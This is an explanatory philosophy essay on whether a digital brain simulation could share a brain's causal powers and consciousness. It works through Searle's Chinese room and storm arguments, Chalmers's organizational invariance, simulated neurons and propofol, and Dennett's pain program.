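# Can a digital simulation of a brain have the brain's causal powers?

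## The question and the terms it needs

A brain simulation is a computer's calculation of how a brain's cells and chemicals would change over time. Neuroscientists use such simulations to study how nerve cells behave together. Philosophers and many neuroscientists disagree about whether a computer running a perfect simulation of a conscious brain would itself be conscious. Some think it would, because a mind depends on the pattern in which its states cause one another, and a computer can have that pattern too. Others think the computer would only calculate what a conscious brain would do, just as a computer simulating the weather calculates where rain will fall without producing any. On their view, it would lack the brain's causal powers, a phrase from the philosopher John Searle's 1980 argument that running a program is not enough for understanding.

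In this report, "conscious" means having experience of any sort. Following Thomas Nagel, the neuroscientist Anil Seth writes in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that a thing is conscious if there is something it is like to be that thing. Seth thinks this is probably true of a bat and probably not of a stone. Whether a machine would behave intelligently is a separate question.

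### One step of a simulated neuron

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is one of the simplest and most widely used models of a nerve cell. A nerve cell keeps a voltage across its outer membrane. Incoming current charges the membrane, the charge slowly leaks away, and if the voltage passes a certain level, the cell fires a spike, the brief electrical pulse it uses to signal other cells. *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, a section of the neuroscience textbook *Neuronal Dynamics*, treats the membrane as a leaky capacitor, so incoming current either charges the membrane or escapes through a resistance. This gives an equation for how fast the voltage changes.

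A digital computer usually handles such an equation in small jumps of time. The documentation of one neural simulator, BindsNET's *Neural model specifications*, uses jumps of one millisecond in its examples. The simplest rule for a single jump is

new V = V + (Δt / τ) × [ (V_rest − V) + I / g ]

V is the present voltage, and Δt is the length of the time jump. The time constant τ measures how slowly the membrane responds, V_rest is the voltage an undisturbed cell returns to, I is the incoming current, and g is the conductance of the leak, or how easily charge escapes.

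*The Leaky Integrate-and-Fire (LIF) Neuron Model*, a Neuromatch Academy tutorial by Gu, Li and colleagues, uses typical values of −75 millivolts for the resting voltage, −55 millivolts for the threshold, 10 milliseconds for the time constant and 10 nanosiemens for the leak conductance. Suppose the cell is at rest and a current of 300 picoamperes starts flowing in. Dividing the current by the conductance gives 30 millivolts. The other term in the bracket is zero because the cell is still at its resting voltage. One millisecond is a tenth of the time constant, so in that time the voltage rises by a tenth of 30 millivolts, or 3 millivolts, to −72 millivolts.

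On the second step the leak pulls back a little. The bracket now comes to 27, the voltage goes up by 2.7, and the result is −69.3. Every rise is nine tenths of the one before. On the eleventh step the voltage goes from −55.46 to −54.41, which is past the threshold, so the program notes the time of a spike, puts the voltage back to −75 and holds it there for two milliseconds. An exact solution of the equation has the crossing at 10.99 milliseconds, so the jumps did little harm. (They did some: after one millisecond the exact voltage is −72.15. Gu and colleagues use jumps of a tenth of a millisecond, which shrinks the error.)

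A large simulation repeatedly carries out this kind of process for many cells and the connections between them. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, a paper in the philosophy of science, describes one that Izhikevich and Edelman published in 2008, with a million spiking neurons and half a billion synapses. It needed more than two billion linked equations and ran on 60 processors.

That first step, from −75 to −72, is physically different in a living cell and in the computer. In the cell, 300 picoamperes flowing for a millisecond raise the voltage by bringing in the charge of about 1.9 million sodium ions. In the computer, the number −75 is stored in memory as a row of tiny capacitors, some charged and some empty. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* says there are usually 32 to a number, though it warns that this picture is over-simplified. One capacitor gives the sign, eight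 give the scale and 23 give the digits. The processor copies the pattern into its own circuits, transistors switch as it multiplies and adds, and it writes the answer back. The codes for −75 and −72 differ in only two places, so two capacitors that held charge end up empty and the other thirty end up as they were. No voltage in the machine has to rise by three millivolts, and no ion crosses a membrane.

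The model also leaves out much of the cell. Burkitt (2006), in *A review of the integrate-and-fire neuron model*, points out that it does not include the changes in voltage and conductance that drive a spike. In Gu and colleagues' graphs, the plotting code adds 20 millivolts to the curve at each firing time just to show the reader a peak. A more detailed model would calculate the missing changes too, but this would only put more numbers in memory. It would not add sodium ions to the computer, and because the objection about causal powers concerns the ions, a more detailed model does not answer it.

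### Simulation, implementation and duplication

A *simulation* is a physical process whose states someone uses to represent and calculate the successive states of another process. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* describes students who simulate the spread of a forest fire with candles on a large chessboard. Each candle stands for a tree. The students light the one in the middle, then follow a rule, lighting the candles next to a burning one and removing those that have burned. The flames are real, but this is only a simulation because the students spread the fire by hand.

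Now suppose the students use matches, set so close together that each burning match lights its neighbours. They light one and do nothing more. Heat spreads the fire, as it does in a forest, so the board is a small *duplicate* of a forest fire. Duplication means reproducing a system's relevant physical properties and causal processes as well as its mathematical pattern. Only the relevant properties need to be reproduced. The matches are not made of oak or pine, and a total artificial heart, which the same paper counts as a duplicate, is not a natural heart. Which properties are relevant depends on what one wants to explain, and for consciousness there is no agreed list.

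*Implementation* requires less than duplication. A physical system implements a computation when its states change in step with the states of the computation, and would do so for every relevant input. Suppose a staircase lamp has a switch at the top and another at the bottom, and flipping either one changes the lamp. The wiring implements a rule (the lamp is on when exactly one switch is up) because it follows that rule for all four settings of the switches, including any that nobody has tried today. A film of the lamp going on and off matches the rule only for the evening it recorded. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026), the neuroscientist Ryota Kanai and the philosopher Shuqin Ma include the requirement to cover every relevant input in their definition. They do so to rule out the "cheap trick" of fitting a computation to one recorded run afterwards.

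The simulated neuron passes this test, but a printed list of its voltages does not. If the input current is 100 picoamperes instead of 300, the simulated voltage levels off near −65 millivolts without a spike, while the printed list still shows the voltages for 300.

### Causes and interventions

A *causal power* is something a thing can bring about or undergo because of its properties. A lump of sugar can sweeten tea and can dissolve, and it has both powers even while it sits in the bowl. A *counterfactual* is a truth about what would have happened had things been different, for example that the toast would have burned on a higher setting.

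Philosophers such as James Woodward, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, distinguish causes from things that merely accompany an effect by using the idea of an *intervention*, a change made to one part of a system from outside. X causes Y if changing X in this way would change Y. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of a barometer, whose reading falls before a storm. Pushing the needle down doesn't bring a storm, because air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. The change also has to be "surgical", meaning that it can affect Y only through X. Giving patients a drug fails this test if they recover because someone handed them a pill and would have recovered as well on a pill of chalk, since giving the drug then affects their health by a route that bypasses the drug. The account doesn't explain causation in terms of anything more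 basic, because to intervene is already to cause something. It also applies where people can't intervene, as with the moon's gravity, which causes the tides.

The same test works inside a computer. Suppose a technician stops the simulated neuron after its fourth step, overwrites the stored voltage with −50 and lets the program continue, and it immediately records a spike. The stored voltage is then a cause of the recorded spike, by the same standard that makes the membrane's voltage a cause of the real one. The curve on the screen is more like the barometer needle, because redrawing it doesn't change the next voltage.

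The *causal structure* of a system is the pattern of which parts affect which others, and how, whatever the parts consist of. On one bicycle the brake lever pulls a steel cable, and on another it pushes fluid down a hose. In both, squeezing the lever presses the pads against the wheel, and squeezing harder presses them harder. The two brakes have the same causal structure when described in terms of levers and pads, but not when described in terms of strands of wire and drops of fluid. A similar difficulty arises for the simulated neuron, because the technician can change the stored voltage only by changing the charge on some capacitors. The machine has a structure much like the model neuron's when described by its stored voltages, and a very different one when described by its capacitors and transistors. The interventionist test applies to both descriptions and doesn't determine which one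 to use.

### Three questions that run together

A running simulation has causal powers. It is an electrical process in a machine, which draws current, warms the room and can move a robot arm if someone connects one. The dispute is about simulations running on physical computers. Anyone who denies that these have causal powers is probably thinking of the program as a mathematical object, which has no physical effects.

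A digital simulation of a brain does not have all of the brain's causal powers, and no party to the debate needs to claim that it does. An ordinary computer can't release dopamine into living tissue, for example, as a brain can. This is a weaker point against simulated minds than it may seem. Searle wrote of machines with "internal causal powers equivalent to those of brains", and *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* examines what that could mean. If it means every power, then a machine that understood Chinese would have to copy a particular Chinese speaker's brain, with all its memories and emotions. That standard is far too strict, since even one Chinese speaker's brain would lack causal powers equivalent to another's.

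People disagree about whether the simulation has the causal powers that matter for a mind, and the answers to the other two questions don't settle it. Kanai and Ma argue that calling something a simulation describes how an observer uses it, not which causal structure it has, so anyone who denies that a simulated brain is conscious should name the structure it lacks. That seems fair, but anyone who says the simulation has everything that matters should likewise explain what matters. Kanai and Ma prove that if consciousness depends only on a certain kind of causal and computational organization, then two systems that share the organization share the consciousness. They acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from their definitions, and they don't claim to have proved that consciousness depends only on such organization.

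### Two answers, and the room between them

*Computational functionalism* is the view that implementing the right computation is enough for consciousness. It grew out of functionalism, which Seth summarizes as the view that consciousness depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of. Computational functionalism adds that the relevant activities are computations. If so, a nerve cell's chemistry matters only as a means of carrying out the computation, and another material might work just as well.

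*Biological naturalism* is the view that consciousness is caused by, or depends on, biological properties of living brains or bodies. In Seth's version, only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them, and he allows that life need not be carbon-based. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel complains in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* that biological naturalists do not always make clear which property animals have that computers lack, or why it should matter. Seth says his arguments make computational functionalism less plausible but do not disprove it.

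Someone can reject computational functionalism without becoming a biological naturalist. Consciousness might depend on what a system does, including things that are not computation. Seth calls this position non-computational functionalism, credits it to the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, and says it might involve continuous electromagnetic fields and the exact timing of events. In the standard theory of computation only the order of the steps counts, so a computation is the same whether it takes a second or a year. In a brain the timing might matter too, and the same might be true of a machine that is clearly not alive. Kleiner makes a related point against Seth in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, arguing that most of the properties Seth considers might not be unique to living things.

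Accepting or rejecting computational functionalism also doesn't settle whether an ordinary digital computer could be conscious. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) separates the two questions. A computational functionalist may think that consciousness requires analog computation, which works with continuously varying quantities and which a digital simulation of a brain would not perform. Someone who thinks computation is not enough may still accept that a digital computer could be conscious if its hardware had the right physical architecture.

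## The simulated storm and the simulated stomach

The best-known argument that a simulated brain would lack the brain's causal powers comes from Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle argued against what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things, and does so because of the program. He did not object to using computers as tools for studying the mind.

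Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with piles of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules tell the man which characters to hand out in response to others, and he can follow them by the characters' shapes alone. He doesn't know that the characters coming in are questions about a story, or that the ones he hands out are answers as good as a native speaker's. He does what a computer does when it runs a program, and he understands none of the Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

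### The man and the water pipes

Searle tried this example on researchers in artificial intelligence, and much of his paper answers their replies. The brain simulator reply, which he traces to Berkeley and M.I.T., replaces the rules about Chinese characters with a program that simulates every firing at every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain while she reads a story and answers questions about it. The computer could run many programs side by side, as brains seem to. Defenders of the reply argue that anyone who denies that this machine understands the story should explain how the speaker does, since the two seem to do the same thing at the level of the synapses.

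Searle first remarks that this is an odd reply for a believer in strong AI to make. The attraction of strong AI was that the mind is to the brain as a program is to its hardware, so people could study the mind without doing neurophysiology. He then changes the room so that the man operates an elaborate set of water pipes and valves, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse in the speaker's brain. When Chinese characters arrive, the man looks up in his English rulebook which valves to open and close, and after all the right "firings" a Chinese answer comes out at the far end. Searle thinks it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. If someone says that the man and the pipes understand it together, Searle answers that the man could memorize the whole system and do the firings in his imagination. The whole system would then be inside the man, and he still wouldn't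 know what the story was about.

Searle argues that the brain simulator copies "the wrong things about the brain". It copies the formal structure of the neuron firings, meaning their order and the rules that lead from one to the next. It leaves out the brain's causal properties, especially its ability to produce intentional states, which are states that are about something, such as a belief about rain.

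The pipes show this only to someone who already agrees that they understand nothing, and the picture wins agreement partly by being small. Izhikevich and Edelman's simulation had half a billion synapses, far fewer than a human brain has. A man turning one valve a second, without sleep, would need nearly sixteen years to touch each of half a billion valves once. A judgement about a plumber among some taps is poor evidence about a machine of that size. (It is equally poor evidence for anyone who feels sure that the machine would understand.)

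The step in which the man memorizes everything is also open to doubt. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, the philosopher David Chalmers (2012) argues that someone running such a system in his head should not expect to share its experiences, any more than he would share those of an ant that had crawled into his skull. Searle had already answered a version of this idea by saying that the supposed second system knows only which squiggle follows which. But that describes what the man knows, and the dispute is about whether the system he is running knows anything more.

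Searle thinks that things other than brains could understand. People are machines, he says, and they think. An artificial machine with neurons enough like ours could think too, and perhaps Martians think using some other chemistry. He denies only that anything could understand solely because it runs a program. The same program could run on water pipes, wind machines or, in an example he takes from the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. Running the program therefore can't depend on a causal power that only one of these materials has. According to Searle, the only causal power a formal model has, when something is running it, is "to produce the next stage of the formalism".

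Searle means this as a dismissal, but he concedes a good deal by saying it. The simulated neuron's stored voltage has this sort of power over the next stored voltage. A computational functionalist thinks that such powers, in a system with the right organization, are the ones that matter for a mind. Searle needs a reason to think they are not enough, and near the end of the paper he looks for one in examples that don't involve minds.

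### Fire, rain, milk and sugar

Searle writes that nobody expects a computer simulation of a fire to burn down the neighbourhood, or a simulated rainstorm to leave everyone drenched. He argues that we have no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything. He adds that nobody would try to get milk by simulating lactation, or sugar by simulating photosynthesis.

To make one molecule of glucose by photosynthesis, a plant uses six molecules of carbon dioxide and six of water, and gives off six of oxygen. A program can simulate this by repeatedly subtracting six from its carbon dioxide and water counts, adding one to its glucose count and adding six to its oxygen count. The arithmetic may match a real leaf perfectly, but the computer produces no glucose.

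Another common example is a simulated stomach, which digests no food. Kanai and Ma mention it before they criticize the argument. Searle's 1980 paper uses a real stomach to make a different argument. A stomach takes in food, transforms it and passes on the results, so one could describe it as processing information and even as running a program. If running a program were enough for understanding, he says, stomachs would understand things. Chalmers has a good answer to this. Every physical system implements some computation, but computational functionalists claim only that certain computations are enough for a mind, and they have no reason to think that a stomach implements one of those.

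Lerchner's *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) separates simulating consciousness from instantiating it, or really having it, much as Searle separates simulation from duplication. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind but does not present his findings as the company's view, according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026). He does not think consciousness has to be biological, but he argues that if an artificial system were ever conscious, it would be because of its particular physical constitution. His main argument, which is separate from the one about storms, is that a physical process counts as a computation only relative to someone who interprets it.

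Rain wets things outside the storm, but consciousness is not an effect on things outside the brain, since a brain doesn't make bystanders conscious. So it hardly matters that a simulated storm leaves the computer room dry. Sugar is a better example because a leaf makes it inside itself, and a computer simulating a leaf has no sugar inside it.

Searle's 1980 paper is mostly about understanding, but in later work he made the same comparison for consciousness. In steps, the argument goes:

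1. A computer can simulate a storm without wetting anything, and photosynthesis without making sugar.
2. So a simulation of a process can lack properties that the process itself has.
3. Consciousness, like wetness and sugar, depends on physical features that a computer does not gain by calculating them.
4. So a computer does not become conscious by simulating a conscious brain.

Nobody disputes steps 1 and 2, but they show only that a simulation can lack some properties, not which ones it lacks in a given case. The argument depends on step 3, the claim that consciousness is like wetness or sugar. More examples of fires and hurricanes can't support that claim, because they aren't about consciousness.

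Searle argues that intentionality is a biological phenomenon, and so is as likely as lactation to depend on the particular biochemistry that produces it. He doesn't say which part of the biochemistry matters, and the fact that an ability is biological is weak evidence that it depends on particular biochemistry. Adding up a restaurant bill is biological in the same sense, since people do it with their brains and a stroke can take the ability away, but adding doesn't require a brain.

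### A calculator inside a computer

Suppose a laptop program simulates a pocket calculator by working out the voltage on every wire of the calculator's chip. Someone enters 17 + 25 on the simulated keys, and the simulated display shows 42. The simulated calculator has really added the two numbers, just as someone who finishes an old video game on a program that simulates the original console has really finished the game.

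The simulated calculator can add, but it has no weight or battery of its own. So even for a calculator, whether a simulation is "the real thing" depends on the property in question.

The simulated calculator is a counterexample to the claim that a simulation of something is never an instance of it. Searle comes close to making that claim when he writes that confusing simulation with duplication is the same mistake for pain, love and cognition as it is for fires and rainstorms. But he also grants that his desk adding machine can calculate, though he says it has no idea that "4" means 4. He could therefore accept that the simulated calculator adds, but deny that this shows a simulation could know what a number means or feel pleased at getting the sum right. The example shows that a simulation can have some properties of the thing it simulates, but it gives no reason to think that consciousness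 is one of them.

Searle also thinks people make an exception for the mind because they are dualists without knowing it. They deny that the mind is a separate substance, he says, but still believe that it has no essential connection with the brain's physical properties. That belief is not enough to make someone a dualist. Addition has no essential connection with brass or silicon either, and accepting this does not make anyone a dualist about adding machines.

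### Changing the materials

Chalmers offers a way to tell which properties carry over to a simulation. He considers changes that leave a system's causal structure intact, such as moving or stretching the whole system, replacing a small part with another that responds to its neighbours in the same way, or replacing a mechanical link in a telephone exchange with an electrical one. A property that survives every such change is an *organizational invariant*.

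Most properties depend on more than causal structure. Chalmers gives the example of a tube of toothpaste. If you squash it into a ball or fill it with peanut butter, it is no longer a tube of toothpaste, even if its parts still interact as before. To test whether a property depends only on causal structure, you change the materials, keep the causal structure, and check whether the property remains.

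A system can have a stomach's causal structure without digesting anything. If a surgeon could gradually replace the parts of a stomach, and everything in it, with pieces of metal that affected one another in the same pattern, at some point the stomach would stop breaking down food and extracting energy. "Causal structure" here means the pattern of interaction and excludes the chemistry. If it included the chemistry, nothing made of other materials could share a stomach's causal structure, and replacing the parts could not test whether digestion depends on that structure alone.

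Flight fails the test for another reason, which is that it needs air and some height. In Chalmers's example, an aeroplane on the ground isn't flying, even though its parts can go on interacting as they did. The material matters much less than it does for digestion, since aircraft makers have replaced a lot of aluminium with carbon fibre and the planes still fly. So a property can fail the test without depending on any particular material, let alone living tissue. If consciousness is like flight, a computer simulating a brain might lack it while some quite different machine had it. Searle and Lerchner both allow for that possibility.

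Addition passes this test. An old mechanical adding machine has a wheel for each digit. To add 25 to 17, the operator sets the machine to 17 and turns the units wheel five places, from 7 to 2. As the wheel passes from 9 to 0, a pin pushes the tens wheel on by one. The operator then turns the tens wheel two more places, and the machine shows 42. A mechanic could replace the pin with an electrical contact and a small motor, and then replace the wheels with stored digits. The machine would still add as long as passing 9 moved the next digit up by one.

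Simulated chess also seems to be real chess. Players missing a bishop can use a bottle cap, and a chess program uses a stored number. A king in checkmate has no legal move in any of these versions, and a grandmaster who loses to a program has lost at chess. It is no objection that the stored numbers are chess pieces only because people treat them as chess pieces, since that is just as true of the bottle cap and the wooden bishop.

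Whether memory passes the test depends on what the word means. If it means that an event changes something inside a system and the change later affects what the system does, memory passes, because this is only a pattern of causes. Chalmers thinks belief, learning and perception are properties of this kind, which we identify by what they do. But remembering a grandmother's kitchen also requires having been in it. A perfect copy of the person, made this morning, would have the right inner states but would never have been in the kitchen. Chalmers makes a similar exception for knowledge, which depends partly on a person's surroundings. Remembering the kitchen can also involve an experience, such as picturing its yellow walls. Examining the pattern of causes can't show whether a simulation would have that experience, because the test was supposed to establish whether experience depends only on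 the pattern.

Chalmers replies that a hurricane has to involve wind and air because that is part of what the word means, whereas there is "no such obvious objection" to treating cognition as an organizational invariant. That is a fair reply to the hurricane example, but it gives little support to a positive claim about experience. Someone who had never heard of enzymes might see no obvious objection to a metal stomach. Chalmers also accepts that a conscious experience has a particular feel, and that defining it by what it does seems unlikely to work. So he needs a separate argument that experience is an organizational invariant, and he offers one in which someone replaces a brain's neurons one at a time.

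Even if that argument works, the computer must also have the brain's causal structure, and calculating the brain's behaviour correctly may not be enough to give it that. Chalmers thinks a suitably designed simulation would have it. In *The causal topography of cognition*, a commentary on Chalmers's paper, Harnad (2012) holds that a computer can simulate the causal structure of cognition but cannot implement it. He adds that even if the relevant structure is physical and dynamic, explaining how and why anyone feels anything may remain an insoluble problem.

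### Salt in simulated water

Kanai and Ma instead question whether simulated water is as powerless as it looks. They agree that it does not wet the computer, but inside the simulation it can float or sink a simulated body and dissolve simulated salt.

Suppose a program simulates a spoonful of salt dissolving in a glass of water. At each step, the stored values for the water help determine how much of the salt is still solid. If a programmer deletes the water halfway through, the remaining salt stays solid. By the interventionist standard, the simulated water therefore causes the change in the simulated salt. These causes and effects are real, but they occur in the computer's memory, so someone who only looks for water outside the computer will miss them. Kanai and Ma think critics of simulated minds make the same mistake when they look for the mind's effects in the wrong place. A simulated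 brain could act on a simulated body in a simulated room as a real brain acts on a real body.

This seems right as a point about causation, but it doesn't show that a simulated brain would have any experience. No salt crystal breaks up in the simulation. The figures for the salt change in the pattern that dissolving salt would follow, but that isn't enough for dissolving, which has to happen to a substance. Likewise, a simulation of a brain in pain would contain figures that change in the pattern that pain follows. To conclude that something hurts, one has to assume that the pattern is enough for pain. That assumption is computational functionalism, or something very close to it, so the water example can't be an argument for it.

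Kanai and Ma accept that an ordinary digital simulation may lack consciousness if consciousness depends on biological chemistry as such. They use their water example only to show that "it has no causal powers of its own" doesn't follow from "it doesn't wet the computer".

The accuracy of a brain simulation doesn't by itself show that the computer running it is conscious, just as the accuracy of a leaf simulation doesn't show that there is sugar in the computer. Searle's opponents sometimes wrote as if it did, and the comparison with storms and stomachs is a good objection to them, but it doesn't show that the computer isn't conscious.

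Chalmers himself says that most properties are not organizational invariants, which might suggest that consciousness isn't one either, but the odds depend on which properties we count. A simulation supplies none of the things that bodies make, such as milk, sweat and stomach acid, but it does many of the things that people do with their minds, such as adding, playing chess and storing what happened yesterday. Consciousness has something in common with both groups, because as far as anyone knows only living bodies have ever produced it, and people find it in themselves when they think and remember.

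## A drug given to a brain and to its simulation

An injected anaesthetic makes a patient unconscious within about a minute. The same drug would not anaesthetize a computer, even one simulating every synapse in that patient's brain. So the brain seems to have a causal power that the simulation lacks. This example is more relevant to the dispute than those of rain or sugar, because the drug changes consciousness.

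### From the molecule to the patient

Propofol is the drug anaesthetists most often use to make people unconscious. A typical dose for a 70-kilogram adult is about 140 milligrams, or 14 millilitres of a white emulsion. The blood carries it to the brain, where it binds to GABA-A receptors, proteins in nerve cell membranes that each have a channel through the middle. One nerve cell makes the next less likely to fire by releasing the chemical GABA, which binds to the receptor and opens the channel. Chloride ions then flow through and hold the cell's voltage below its firing threshold. Propofol binds to a different place on the same protein and keeps the channel open for longer.

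Suppose an inhibitory current starts at 50 picoamperes and dies away with a decay time of 5 milliseconds, meaning that it falls to 37 per cent of its size in that time. The total charge is the starting current multiplied by the decay time, which comes to 0.25 picocoulombs, or about 1.6 million chloride ions. If propofol stretches the decay time to 10 milliseconds, the total is 0.5 picocoulombs. The current starts no stronger than before, but it delivers twice the charge. (These figures are only an illustration. The real stretch depends on the dose and the cell.)

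When cells inhibit one another for longer, their rhythms change. Electrodes on the scalp pick up a strong rhythm of about ten cycles a second at the front of the head, along with slow waves that come less than once a second. Around this stage, the patient stops answering questions.

Researchers know where propofol binds to the GABA-A receptor, but they don't know why a brain in these rhythms should have no experience. A common suggestion is that distant parts of the cortex can no longer affect one another in the usual way. Propofol also acts on other channels, so its action on the GABA-A receptor may not explain all of its effects.

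### Changing a 5 to a 10

A simulation can store an inhibitory current as a number and shrink it at every step. With steps of one millisecond and a decay time of 5 milliseconds, the program multiplies the current by 0.82 each time. With a decay time of 10 milliseconds, it multiplies by 0.90. After five steps, a current that started at 50 picoamperes has fallen to 18 in the first case and 30 in the second. To give the simulated drug, a programmer changes the stored decay time from 5 to 10.

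This change affects the simulated neuron described earlier, which fires 10.99 milliseconds after a current of 300 picoamperes begins. If one of these inhibitory currents starts at the same moment, the exact solution of the equation shows that the neuron fires at 12.09 milliseconds without the simulated drug and at 12.94 with it, a delay of 0.85 milliseconds. In a network, many such delays can add up to a new rhythm.

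The simulated patient receives propofol when one tiny capacitor in the computer's memory loses its charge and another gains some. A more detailed program could also calculate how much of the drug reaches the brain and what share of the receptors it occupies.

In *Potential Network Mechanisms Mediating Electroencephalographic Beta Rhythm Changes during Propofol-Induced Paradoxical Excitation* (2008), McCarthy, Brown and Kopell investigated why small doses of propofol, a drug that strengthens inhibition, can make people more excited. They simulated networks of 2 to 230 neurons and represented propofol by making the inhibitory currents larger and longer. In the bigger networks, the inhibitory cells stopped firing together and split into groups that fired at different times, and the simulated brain waves sped up as a lightly sedated patient's do. These changes came from the interaction between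 the longer currents and another current in the same cells, and were not programmed in directly.

In *Thalamocortical model for a propofol-induced α-rhythm associated with loss of consciousness* (2010), Ching, Cimenser and colleagues added the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Their simulated propofol made the thalamus and the cortex oscillate together at about ten cycles a second. They suggest that a cortex locked into this rhythm may respond less to the outside world. Their model was meant to explain only this rhythm and did not account for the slow waves, which Kopell's group studied in later work.

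Deco, Cruzat and colleagues (2018) modelled LSD's effects across the whole brain in *Whole-Brain Multimodal Neuroimaging Model Using Serotonin Receptor Maps Explains Non-linear Functional Effects of LSD*. LSD acts largely through one kind of serotonin receptor, and brain scans show how dense those receptors are in each region. The model treats each region as a pool of excitatory and inhibitory cells. To simulate the drug, the researchers made each region respond more steeply to its input, in proportion to its density of these receptors. The simulated activity then resembled scans of people who had taken LSD, and the match got worse when the researchers shuffled the receptor map. However, they chose the strength of the simulated drug to fit those same scans, so the model did not predict the effects of a dose in micrograms. Nothing in the model corresponds to a report of what the drug was like.

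### Four ways of giving the drug

When an anaesthetist injects propofol into a patient, the drug acts by binding to proteins in the brain. Those same proteins carry the currents that control when cells fire.

If someone poured the propofol over the computer, the emulsion, which is mostly water with some soya oil and egg lecithin, might well cause a short circuit. That would stop the simulation, but it wouldn't anaesthetize anything, since milk would do the same. In a brain under propofol, the cells keep firing, but in a different rhythm. Pure propofol is an oily liquid that barely conducts electricity, so it would probably just sit on the circuit board. The computer has no part that propofol fits and that also controls the simulated neurons.

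The simulated drug changes the simulated rhythm and, if the program includes a body, slows the simulated breathing. It doesn't sedate the technician running the program. If the simulation was conscious beforehand, it may now have lost consciousness. But the numbers would change in the same way if it had never been conscious, so we can't learn from the experiment whether it was.

A sensor could also connect the real drug to the simulation. Instruments can already measure propofol in a patient's breath. Suppose a similar sensor sits in a beaker, and the program uses its reading to set the decay time, so that a strong enough solution raises it from 5 to 10. Adding propofol to the beaker then delays the simulated spikes, but adding milk doesn't. By the interventionist standard, the real drug causes the delay, and it does so by a route that depends on its being propofol.

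The molecule touches only the sensor, though. With a different line of code, the same reading would shorten the simulated inhibitory currents or control something unrelated, such as the volume of a radio. In the brain, propofol binds to the channel that carries the current, with no separate reading in between. A critic of simulated minds can accept that the sensor gives the computer a power to respond to propofol but deny that this is the brain's power.

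### Chemistry and its counterparts

Critics often make this point about other organs. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) repeats the observation that a perfect simulation of a kidney does not urinate. The kidney example adds little to those of the stomach and the leaf.

A critic can make a stronger case by pointing out how many chemical changes affect a brain. Alcohol, caffeine and lack of oxygen all do, and so may a compound that a chemist makes for the first time next year, even if nobody knows how it works. A simulation responds only to what someone has put into it or connected to it, so the brain has indefinitely many chemical powers that the simulation lacks. These powers matter to the brain's normal working, since drugs act on the same receptors that carry the brain's own signals. If those chemical processes produce consciousness, then a simulation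 lacks what produces it, because it has none of them.

The functionalist replies that the critic has made the wrong comparison. Take the two bicycle brakes again, the one with a cable and the one with fluid in a hose. Air in the hose weakens the fluid brake. Pumping air at the cable does nothing, but nobody would conclude that the cable brake isn't really a brake. The matching change is to slacken the cable. In the same way, the counterpart of injecting propofol into a brain is changing the 5 to a 10, and pouring propofol over the computer has no more to do with it than pumping air at a cable. Kanai and Ma build this requirement into their account of when a simulation shares a brain's organization. Each relevant intervention on the brain needs a partner in the simulation, and the two must have matching consequences, including consequences for the internal parts. (Their formal version comes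 up again with lookup tables.)

This seems to me a good reply to the complaint about pouring, but it requires a simulation detailed enough to have the counterparts. A model that represents propofol only as a longer decay time can't predict what a new compound would do. A simulation that calculated the shapes of the receptors might, if someone entered the molecule's structure. So the critic is right that a coarse simulation lacks many of the brain's chemical responses, even in this matched sense.

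It doesn't follow that the missing responses matter for consciousness, since some animals also lack responses to particular chemicals. Chillies burn a person's mouth because capsaicin, the hot ingredient, activates a receptor that also responds to heat. In birds the corresponding receptor responds to heat but hardly at all to capsaicin, so birds can eat chillies without discomfort. Nobody takes this as evidence that birds feel nothing. In 2003 Uwe Rudolph's group in Zurich described mice with one changed amino acid in one part of the GABA-A receptor. Propofol affected them much less than other mice, but that is no reason to think they were less conscious before the injection.

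The critic can answer that these animals still respond to many other chemicals, while a simulation with no sensors responds to none. That is true, but it changes the claim from consciousness requiring a response to propofol to consciousness requiring some chemical responses. The most plausible candidates are the brain's responses to its own chemicals, such as GABA. A simulation has counterparts for these too, so the critic needs a reason why the counterparts are not enough. The propofol example shows that chemical changes can end consciousness in a brain, but it doesn't provide that reason, because we would expect the same result if the chemistry mattered only because it controls which cells fire and when.

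### Dennett's pain program

The philosopher Daniel Dennett discusses painkillers and anaesthetics at length in *Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain* (1978), also in his collection *Brainstorms* (1981). He imagines trying to satisfy a sceptic by writing a program that simulates pain. Despite the title, he doesn't argue that computers are made of the wrong material.

In the first version, someone types in that an anvil has fallen two feet onto a man's left foot, and the computer prints that the man is hopping on his right foot and screaming. The sceptic objects that this covers only behaviour. Dennett adds descriptions of the nerve fibres and the memory of the injury, then a statement that there is a pain, and then a description of how the pain throbs. The sceptic complains that nothing like pain is happening in the computer. Dennett agrees, since the program was only meant to give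 a good description of pain.

Dennett then turns the program into a robot and rewrites its output in the first person. A lopsided flywheel now shakes the whole machine when the program would have printed that the man trembles. Dennett notes that toy makers can already produce tears. A light marked "dull throb" comes on at the right times and has the right effects on everything else. When the sceptic says that a flashing light isn't a throb, Dennett calls the objection unfair, because the sceptic has already accepted titanium legs, and a typewriter in place of a voice.

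I think the sceptic has a stronger point than Dennett allows. Titanium legs are acceptable because legs are for walking and the titanium ones walk. The dispute is over whether we can also identify a throb by what it does. Dennett goes on to say that the sceptic must have wanted real pain to be synthesized all along, as Friedrich Wöhler synthesized real urea in 1828.

Dennett suggests that one fair test of synthetic pain would be whether morphine counteracts it. In people, pain also counteracts morphine. A patient in agony from a blocked heart artery can safely take two to four times the usual dose, but a dose that large may poison the patient if the pain suddenly stops. Dennett quotes a remark from 1883 that pain is the antidote for morphine poisoning, and says that one would do well to slap a patient poisoned this way. He adds in a footnote that a robot could respond to morphine in the right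 way without using the body's chemistry.

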